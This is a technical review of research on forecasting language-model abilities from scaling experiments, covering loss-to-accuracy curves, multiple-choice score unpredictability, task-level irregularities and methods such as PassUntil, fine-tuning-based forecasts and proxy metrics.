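The quantization model assumes that small networks run out of capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked what this limit involves, since a small network can often learn a rare task if it trains on that task alone.

Huang and colleagues start from the scaling law. With unlimited text, the loss due to limited data disappears, but the loss due to limited model size remains. Under the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters would never reach Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, no matter how much text it trained on. This suggests that larger models learn some part of the data that smaller ones never will. Huang and colleagues use this only as motivation because, as they note, the law may not hold at such extremes.

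To find out which part, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 mathematical tasks. Each task has a series of features a network can learn, each less important than the one before. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's importance.

Suppose there are only two tasks, one making up 97% of the examples and the other 3%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first six features of the common task have utilities of 0.97, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.027, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.030. A network with room for five features learns five from the common task and none from the rare one. With room for a sixth, it learns the rare task's main feature, which removes about 61% of its error on that task in one step.

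Huang and colleagues also withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then gave the network a batch of it. Small networks learned a little from each batch and lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Larger networks kept more and built on it with the next batch. They had already learned the common tasks so well that those tasks produced only weak gradients, which no longer overwrote the rare skill.

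The researchers then added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. The gradients of different tasks also interfered less with each other in these models. This is better evidence about language models than the puzzles, because the models also trained on a large body of ordinary text. But the largest had only 4 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the researchers designed the added tasks themselves.

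If the result holds for larger models, an ability that rarely helps to predict text may be missing from every small model in a family, even if those models could learn it from training focused on it. A developer might find such an ability early by training a small model on examples of it.

### Could measurements inside a network give a warning?

An internal measurement can give warning only if it changes before the score does and someone knows in advance what to measure. In the clock addition and odd-or-even experiments, the internal changes came first. For induction heads, Olsson and colleagues showed only that the heads and the skill appeared in the same period. A developer tracking the loss on late tokens would have noticed the skill at about the same time as one watching the heads form.

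Knowing what to measure is harder. Nanda and colleagues did a great deal of work by hand to understand the finished network, then defined their measures using its five frequencies. Even with those measures, they had no general way to predict when the test loss would drop.

A measure that works for one task may also fail on a very similar one. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the use of only a few frequencies is a good sign of progress in clock addition, but clock multiplication needs a different indicator. Networks that had learned multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an effect of the transform used to analyse them. Every number except zero on such a clock is a power of one particular number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. When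 the researchers used a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out.

The parameter movement that Barak and colleagues measured is more general because it can be calculated without knowing which bits matter. But it shows only that a network is learning something. A language model learns many things at once and its parameters change throughout training, so their movement would probably be hard to interpret.

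Researchers can more easily look for a mechanism they already understand. Olsson and colleagues could test any attention head by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking whether the head attended to the right earlier position. Similarly, Huang and colleagues knew which tasks they had added for the OLMo models, so they could search for traces of them.

None of these experiments predicted an unfamiliar ability in a large language model before the model's score began to rise. Nanda and colleagues wrote that making such predictions for larger models would seem to require automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task.

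## How often does lower loss bring a better score on a given task?

On many tasks, a model's score is related to its loss only loosely or not at all, so a developer who has forecast the loss still can't reliably predict the score. In multiple-choice tests, one cause is that the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

### From a probability to a score

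A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any other listed answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) breaks the calculation of a model's score on such questions into steps to find where the score's link with compute weakens.

The calculation starts from the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which is the loss on that answer with its sign reversed. Removing the logarithm gives the probability. The next step divides this by the total probability of all the listed answers to get the right answer's share, which therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

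Take a question about which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis. The table gives invented probabilities for three models of increasing size.

| Model | Carbon dioxide (right) | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Hydrogen | Loss on the right answer | Share of the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.6 | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 3.9 | 33% | 0 |
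| Large | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8 | 60% | 1 |

The right answer becomes more probable each time, so the loss on it falls steadily. But the medium model has also learned that texts about photosynthesis often mention oxygen, and the probability of oxygen rises more than that of carbon dioxide. The score therefore goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, also worsens from 0.50 to 0.71 before improving to 0.26.

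With four answers, a model is certain to be right if the right answer's share of the probability is above a half, and certain to be wrong if it is below a quarter. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong answers. For example, a model that gives the right answer 40% is right if the other three get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets the whole remaining 60%.

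### Where the link with compute weakens

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of public models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They included checkpoints from partway through training, which gave them many levels of compute in each family. For every question, they correlated the result of each step of the calculation with compute. They mainly used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the result always rises with compute and 0 when the two are unrelated.

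On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The right answer's share did so on only about 40%. The Brier score did about as well as the share, and accuracy did worse. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The drop from 90% to 40% is strong evidence that the wrong answers cause much of the trouble, because that step adds only the wrong answers to the calculation. The further drop for accuracy is harder to interpret. If every model below a certain size gets a question wrong and every larger model gets it right, the scores are as orderly as right-or-wrong scores can be. Yet their rank correlation with compute can't exceed about 0.87, and it is above 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of the models. So some of the questions with low correlations for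 accuracy may be quite predictable.

These results qualify the 2023 "mirage" paper, also led by Rylan Schaeffer, in which some jumps in performance disappeared under the Brier score. That score still depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, so a curve without jumps can still be hard to forecast.

To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to know whether a particular wrong answer will become more probable than the right one on a particular question. Knowing the average probability of the wrong answers is not enough. Right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which gives some hope of finding a trend that predicts the wrong answers' probabilities. But among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude.

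### How many tasks follow the loss

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) counted how often scores improve predictably as loss falls. It used data from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), which trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores rose smoothly on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%.

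On the other 28 tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho found five kinds of irregular behaviour:

- Inverse: scores fell as the loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: scores switched between rising and falling.
- Noisy: scores rose, but with wide scatter around the trend.
- Trendless: scores stayed flat or varied too much to show any trend.
- Breakthrough: scores stayed flat, rose abruptly and then levelled off.

Only the breakthrough tasks resemble the sudden abilities in the 2022 catalogue, so jumps are just one way a forecast from loss can fail. A forecaster can predict that a model with lower loss will probably score higher on a noisy task, but even the predicted direction may be wrong on an inverse or nonmonotonic task.

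The 39% figure is rough. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks using informal definitions, and they acknowledge that other researchers might disagree about particular cases. The tasks also came from well-known benchmarks, which are not a random sample of what people want models to do.

Model size matters more. On 29 of the 46 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points or more. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for most of the models tested, and larger models might show a clear trend on them. But anyone trying to predict a new ability has the same problem, because the models they can test can't yet do the task.

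A task can also change category when another group tests it. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared these results with those of a separate project, DataDecide, on ten tasks that both had used, and found that three behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first set of models but followed a clean trend in the second. The two groups had used different prompts, network designs and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend was easier to see in the models of Gadre and colleagues, whose losses covered a wider range. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with very different amounts of noise.

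So whether a task is predictable depends on the testing method and the range of models tested. A developer can't assume that its own models will follow the same kind of curve on a task just because that task is in the list of 18.

### Measuring the loss on different text

Developers often want to know which of two collections of training text is better. To compare them by loss, they have to train a model on each and measure both models' losses on the same text. The choice of that text can change which model has the lower loss.

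Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of English web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted the models' scores against two losses, one measured on C4 web pages and the other on code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, in which a model must pick the most sensible ending for a short passage, the scores of both groups of models followed the same curve when plotted against loss on web pages. When the scores were plotted against loss on code, the C4 models seemed much better because they scored higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when scores were plotted against loss on web pages, but the C4 models looked better when loss on code was used.

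Both plots showed the same models and scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. The likely explanation is that a model trained on a lot of code has a low loss on code, whether or not it is good at understanding stories. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger in general to reach the same loss on code, so it scores higher on a reading task. Someone who saw only the plot with code loss on its axis would conclude that C4 is the better training text, when it may just contain less code.

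### Averages over many tasks

Gadre and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same models, because they looked mainly at averages. They fitted one curve to predict loss from model size and the amount of training text, and another to predict the average error rate on 17 tasks from the loss. They then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using experiments that took a twentieth of its compute.

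The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate. A miss of 80% is very large. If the true error rate were 40%, the forecast would have been either 72% or 8%.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

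Averages are easier to forecast partly because errors on different tasks cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks were each independently off by about 8 points, the forecast for their average would typically be off by only about 2 points. Luck also contributed to the best results in the table. The same method's forecast for a smaller model trained on far more text was off by 3.6%.

The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues used the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points, to measure "signal, not noise". They report that including tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results, but their main forecast concerns tasks that small models can already do to some extent.

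Predicting even an average score requires larger experiments than predicting the loss. Gadre and colleagues needed only models with up to 411 million parameters to forecast the loss. To forecast the average score, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total compute of the experiments about elevenfold. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error in the average score predicted for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

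Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong answers do not average out. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to the right answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. A forecast of the average score can still be accurate. Gadre and colleagues fitted their curve directly to average scores, so it already includes the wrong answers' effect in the smaller models. The curve will work for a larger model if that effect keeps changing in the same way.

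Even an accurately predicted average score can hide a new ability, as the average loss can. The average over 17 tasks rises by 5 points if every task improves by 5 points, or if one task goes from 10% to 95% and the others stay the same. A developer who correctly predicted the average would not know which had happened until the model was ready to test.

### Models trained on the same text

The link between loss and performance is much more stable when the training text stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes this link. They varied one feature of training at a time and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions.

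Models trained on the same text fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size, context length (how much text they can read at once) or optimizer settings. Changing the tokenizer usually shifted the curve only slightly, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a network that carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention heads. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially.

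The table compares Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. It gives each model's average loss on five collections of general text and its average loss on the right answers in five benchmarks.

| Training text | Network | Loss on general text | Loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
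| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two networks gave similar results on each training text, though on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, Llama had the lower loss on general text but the higher loss on right answers. The differences between training texts are much larger. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, predicted general text best, but their loss on right answers was 0.6 to 0.8 higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu models.

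This is good evidence that equal loss brings equal performance when the training text is fixed, but only if performance means loss on the right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that loss easy to predict, before the wrong answers are taken into account. In one example from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge answers followed the curve well, although the model never did better than chance on the questions. A developer could not have used the curve to predict when the model would start answering correctly.

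The best evidence on actual scores comes from Du and colleagues, whose models were trained on the same text and scored about equally well when their loss was equal. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to one exception, a training method that makes a network deeper in stages. Other researchers found that this method changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

### Models trained on different text

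The scores of many public models follow their loss closely if researchers measure the loss on text that resembles the task, even though developers train on different text and rarely publish it. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models from various developers on 12 benchmarks. They measured the loss in bits per character, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. This is also the number of bits per character the text would take up if a program used the model to compress it.

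A straight line fitted the average scores well, with a typical miss of 3.1 percentage points and a correlation of −0.93 (negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score). Most individual benchmarks also came close to a straight line. Huang and colleagues measured loss on text matched to each ability, using recent web pages for general knowledge, Python code for programming and mathematics papers for mathematics. A model trained on a lot of code has a low loss on code and also tends to write better programs, so its loss on code captures much of the effect of its training text. The straight-line fit therefore need not conflict with the finding that training text shifts the curve.

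The correlation was much weaker between loss on web pages and scores in mathematics, and between loss on code and scores in general knowledge. Smaller mismatches also weakened it. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. When models solved mathematical word problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers tracked their scores better than loss on either kind of text alone.

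To use this method, a developer therefore has to know which text resembles the ability. That is easy for Python programming but would be much harder for an ability that nobody has thought of, or one that draws on several kinds of knowledge in unknown proportions.

Huang and colleagues also tested only base models that were already good enough to do the tasks, and they warn that the straight line may not hold before an ability has appeared. Their results therefore don't show whether scores stay flat until the loss falls below some threshold. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because those models appeared to have been trained on some of the benchmark questions. Such training can raise a benchmark score without a matching fall in the loss on other text.

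For programming, the relationship between loss and score may not be linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, measured loss on a new collection of code and gave the models a little extra training to make the comparison fairer. They found a logarithmic relationship between loss and programming ability. If they are right, a straight line fitted to weaker models' scores will mispredict those of stronger models.

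Changes in training text are too important to treat as a special case. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss on a fixed text would have been unfair. Models trained on 2025 text needed about a twelfth of the compute to match those trained on 2019 text. Newer model designs cut the compute needed by much less, a factor of 3.7.

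In Patel and Han's experiments, most of the progress came from better training text, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the choice of training text shifts the link between loss and performance. A curve relating loss to performance in one generation of models may therefore be out of date for the next, even if the loss forecast is right. However, Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model and caution that better text may matter less for larger models.

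### What better tuning can repair

Poor tuning can hide a scaling law for loss, so it might also seem to explain the irregular task scores. In a 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues found that the smallest ones need the most thorough search for good training settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

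At those rates, a researcher who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of finding at least one near the best for the smaller model, and 73% for the larger one. The smallest models will usually look worse than they should, by amounts that vary from one size to the next. These errors matter because researchers fit scaling laws mostly to results from small models.

Better tuning therefore improves forecasts of the loss, but it should have much less effect on the relationship between loss and scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted scores against loss, so a badly tuned model appears on their plots as one with a higher loss. If tuning hardly affects the curve, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, a better-tuned model would be at a lower-loss point on the same curve. Scores on inverse tasks would still fall as the loss fell, and breakthroughs would still come at the same loss.

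Lourie and colleagues point out that a developer who only wants to improve a model, without changing its training text, can still rely on the loss. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute than another, it should also need less compute to reach every ability, including abilities that nobody can predict. They used this reasoning to compare two places to put the layers that keep the numbers inside a transformer within a stable range. The reasoning doesn't work for choosing between training texts, because models trained on different texts can have the same loss but different abilities.

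Before relying on the loss, they checked that both designs had the same accuracy at the same loss. This check required tasks on which small models already show some ability, such as the easier set of ARC questions, so it could not cover abilities that none of the small models had.

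## How can a task score be forecast from smaller models?

Developers usually forecast a task score by testing several small models, fitting a curve to their scores and extending it to the size of the model they plan to build. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public example, in which the company registered its forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

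OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work, and the forecast used a power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

Here C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a very small model has an average of 4, or a typical pass rate of about 2%, and a model with 1,000 times the compute has an average of 2, or 14%. Under this formula, another thousandfold increase in compute halves the average again, to 1, or a pass rate of 37%.

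The formula can't handle a pass rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI did not say how large the errors were.

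The 15 problems the forecast left out are the most relevant to new abilities, since small models rarely or never solved them. The forecast was also for the average logarithm of the pass rate, while people usually quote the average pass rate itself. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

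OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as "hindsight neglect", the betting task from the inverse scaling contest. Scores on this task had declined across OpenAI's older models. Extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored higher.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

In 2024, Meta's team for its Llama 3 models and a separate group, Bhagia and colleagues, predicted benchmark scores in two steps. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the formulas, which with the signs rearranged are:

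loss on right answers = α × C^−β + γ

accuracy = c + a × S(b × (m − loss))

S is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1. The constant c is the chance level, a is the distance from chance to the highest possible score, m is the loss at which accuracy has risen halfway, and b controls how steep the rise is. A developer trains a series of small models, measures each one's accuracy and its loss on the right answers, and fits both curves. The first curve predicts the large model's loss, and the second converts that loss into a score.

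The second step is less reliable. Truong and colleagues note that the fitted S-curve depends on the fitting program's starting values and settings. The loss on right answers also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified as a major cause of unpredictable multiple-choice scores.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the error of a similar S-curve that predicts accuracy from average loss on general text. They gave it each model's true loss, so any error came from converting loss to accuracy. Its predictions were still off by 3.6 percentage points on average. On ten of the benchmarks, always guessing the average score of earlier models was off by about 5.5 points, so the S-curve removed only about a third of the error.

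### Why scores at chance do not locate the rise

All S-curves look much the same on the flat part before they rise. The table shows two invented curves for a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Both have a steepness of 5 and a maximum of 100%, but their midpoints are at losses of 2.0 and 1.0.

| Loss on right answers | Accuracy if the midpoint is 2.0 | Accuracy if the midpoint is 1.0 |
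|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3.0 | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 25.5% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 31% |

Suppose a developer's small models have losses between 3.0 and 4.0, where the two curves differ by at most half a point. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a guessing model's score by about 1.4 points, so the results fit both curves equally well. The developer then correctly forecasts that the large model will have a loss of 1.5. Its accuracy could be 94% or 31%, and the developer can't tell which from the small models' scores.

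A larger test helps only a little. It takes about 30,000 questions to distinguish a score of 25.5% from one of 25.0% with reasonable confidence, and the difference at a loss of 3.0 is even smaller if the true curve is steeper. The problem disappears once one model has clearly begun to improve, because its score shows where the rise starts.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise note that forecasts of later scores can be highly accurate once existing models score above chance. They knew of no earlier method that could use models still at chance to predict when scores would rise, or whether they ever would.

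A more flexible formula doesn't solve this. Caballero and colleagues introduced "broken" scaling laws, which allow a curve to bend where the pattern of improvement changes. They can describe plateaus and sudden rises that a plain power law can't. But the position of the bend is one more constant to estimate, and results from before the bend provide little information about where it is.

Hu and colleagues found that broken scaling laws missed by about 3.5 points on the ten benchmarks, almost the same as the ordinary S-curve. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers fitted both formulas to complete training runs and supplied the true loss. It therefore didn't test whether either formula could predict a rise from early results alone. When they applied the fits to model families with different training text and sizes, the errors were around four times as large as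 on new runs of familiar models.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

If guessing almost never produces a right answer, as when writing computer programs, a developer can look for rare successes in small models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* describes a procedure for this called PassUntil. A model attempts each question until it has succeeded once or twice, and the researchers divide successes by attempts to get its success rate. They allow up to 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

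Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model used for the forecast. One method fitted a single curve to the average score on a benchmark. The other fitted a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the right answer to help with questions that small models hardly ever solved.

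| Task | Actual score | Miss with one curve per benchmark | Miss with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Date questions | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Films from emojis | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

The misses are percentages of the actual scores, which are so low that all the misses are small in absolute terms. The researchers highlight the 0.05% result, but it is the best of four, and the method that produced it did worst on the emoji films.

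The researchers also tried eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the small models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers proved that if success at each step follows their scaling law, improvement on a task with many steps should slow down as models grow. They suggest that a model has several internal ways to solve a task, and that one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fitted the results well, but the researchers had already seen those results when they fitted it.

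PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options succeeds within a few attempts, and the noise from guessing hides any small improvement.

### Fine-tuning small models to bring the rise forward

Fine-tuning means giving a model extra training on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes scores rise above chance in weaker models, and that more examples move the rise further forward. They used this pattern to estimate where the rise would come without any fine-tuning:

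score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

E = k × (log D)^a + h

The loss is the pretraining loss on general text. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, then climbs in a straight line with slope A. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and h are constants. The researchers fine-tune small models on samples of different sizes, fit all the constants together, and then forecast E by reducing D to the handful of examples that would go into an ordinary prompt.

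Snell and colleagues tested this method on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did noticeably better than chance with an ordinary prompt, while both larger models did by the end of their training. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone and compared the forecast with the larger models. They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to find out how far ahead the method could forecast.

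| Task | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss at which scores began to rise. This standard is loose because, under the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, lowering the loss by 0.1 at this scale takes roughly six to nine times the compute, more than any of the leads in the table. The conversion is rough, since OpenLLaMA used different text and a different tokenizer from Hoffmann's models. Many of the misses, however, were much smaller than 0.1. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although another made from weaker models succeeded, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise.

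They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version got only 0.16% right. Using results from fine-tuned versions, Snell and colleagues estimated that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta did not release a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

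It isn't clear why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as the long tasks that models carry out by themselves as agents.

### Fitting scores directly to compute

Some researchers forecast accuracy without using the loss. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, fit accuracy directly against training compute, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. This avoids adding an error in the loss forecast to an error in converting loss to accuracy. But a change in training text or network design can then put the curve out of date without the loss showing it.

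Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far such fits can reach when a model has to write out a solution. They gave Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters 128 problems from GSM8K and another 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each model they estimated the chance of solving a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, then fitted a version of OpenAI's formula with a floor added:

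−log(pass rate) = F + G × C^−k

To test the forecasts, the researchers left the models trained with the most compute out of the fit and predicted the largest model's pass rate from the rest. On GSM8K, with one attempt or 100 attempts per problem, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it needed models with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. For one and 100 attempts, the error then levelled off at roughly 10% of −log(pass rate). If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

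The fitted constants aren't fixed properties of the task. With one attempt per problem, the floor F was about 2, which would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above 14%. But OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, helped by step-by-step prompting and by training text that included some of the benchmark's practice problems. The floor describes the Pythia models and their training, so a developer who changes the training can't rely on it.

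Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a worked solution. The constants in this fit were much more stable, hardly changing even when the largest model included used 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use this formula in advance, a developer would also have to predict the probability that the larger model will give to the solutions.

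### A neural network that continues the curve

Because task scores follow many different patterns, Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict them instead of choosing a formula. They gave it 9,504 score curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 training runs. The models in those runs had between 90 million and 1 billion parameters and used 24 different training texts.

The network receives a model's scores from the first 20% of its training run, the probabilities the model gives to about 256,000 pieces of ordinary text, and the amount of compute between one test and the next. It then predicts the model's score at any later point and gives a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time.

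The network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve, even though the S-curve used the true loss. Its predicted ranges contained 77.6% of the true scores, close to the intended 80%. When Hu and colleagues left 13 tasks out of its training, its error on them was no higher. It also worked on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model that was not a pure transformer. Its error was largest on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, at 5.3 points.

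The network predicts the last 80% of a training run from the first 20%, so its forecasts reach at most five times the compute already used, and only for the same model. These forecasts could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but they can't be made before training begins.

Hu and colleagues found that about 90% of the improvement over the S-curve came from using a flexible network that takes the earlier scores as input, and about 10% from the probabilities on individual pieces of text. If the scores are still at chance after 20% of the run, most of that advantage is probably gone. The network might have learned that curves of a certain kind tend to rise later, but it has no direct evidence of where a new task's curve will rise.

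### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a correct solution. Patel and colleagues use this to measure progress before a model can solve the problem itself. They take a solution written by a person or a stronger model and have the model being tested predict each token in turn.

They record ten statistics at every token, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely and how spread out the model's probabilities are. They average each statistic in eight ways, for example by weighting rare tokens more, which gives 80 possible measures, or proxy metrics. To choose one for a forecast, they fit each measure to the first half of the available checkpoints and pick the one that best predicts the second half.

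They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted curves relating each predictor to accuracy, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps. They then used the curves to predict accuracy at the final checkpoint, at 1.4 million steps, which had used about 18 times as much compute as the first 80,000 steps. The table shows the prediction errors in percentage points.

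| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on web text | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric had the smallest average error, but it was best on only five of the ten benchmarks. Each entry is one forecast for one model, so some of the very small errors are probably luck. Patel and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the method works across model sizes, since all these checkpoints come from one run.

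To forecast a score before the run finishes, a developer would also need to predict the proxy metric. Patel and colleagues predicted it on six harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science and competition programming. When they extrapolated to about four times the compute, their predictions were off by an average of 3% of the metric's range. They did not forecast accuracy on those benchmarks, which are closer to the abilities that would surprise a developer today.

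Proxy metrics did especially well at ranking training texts. Patel and colleagues used models as small as 4 million parameters to predict which of 25 texts would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. With proxy metrics, they ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the texts by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. So very small models contain information about a larger model's performance that their benchmark scores don't show.

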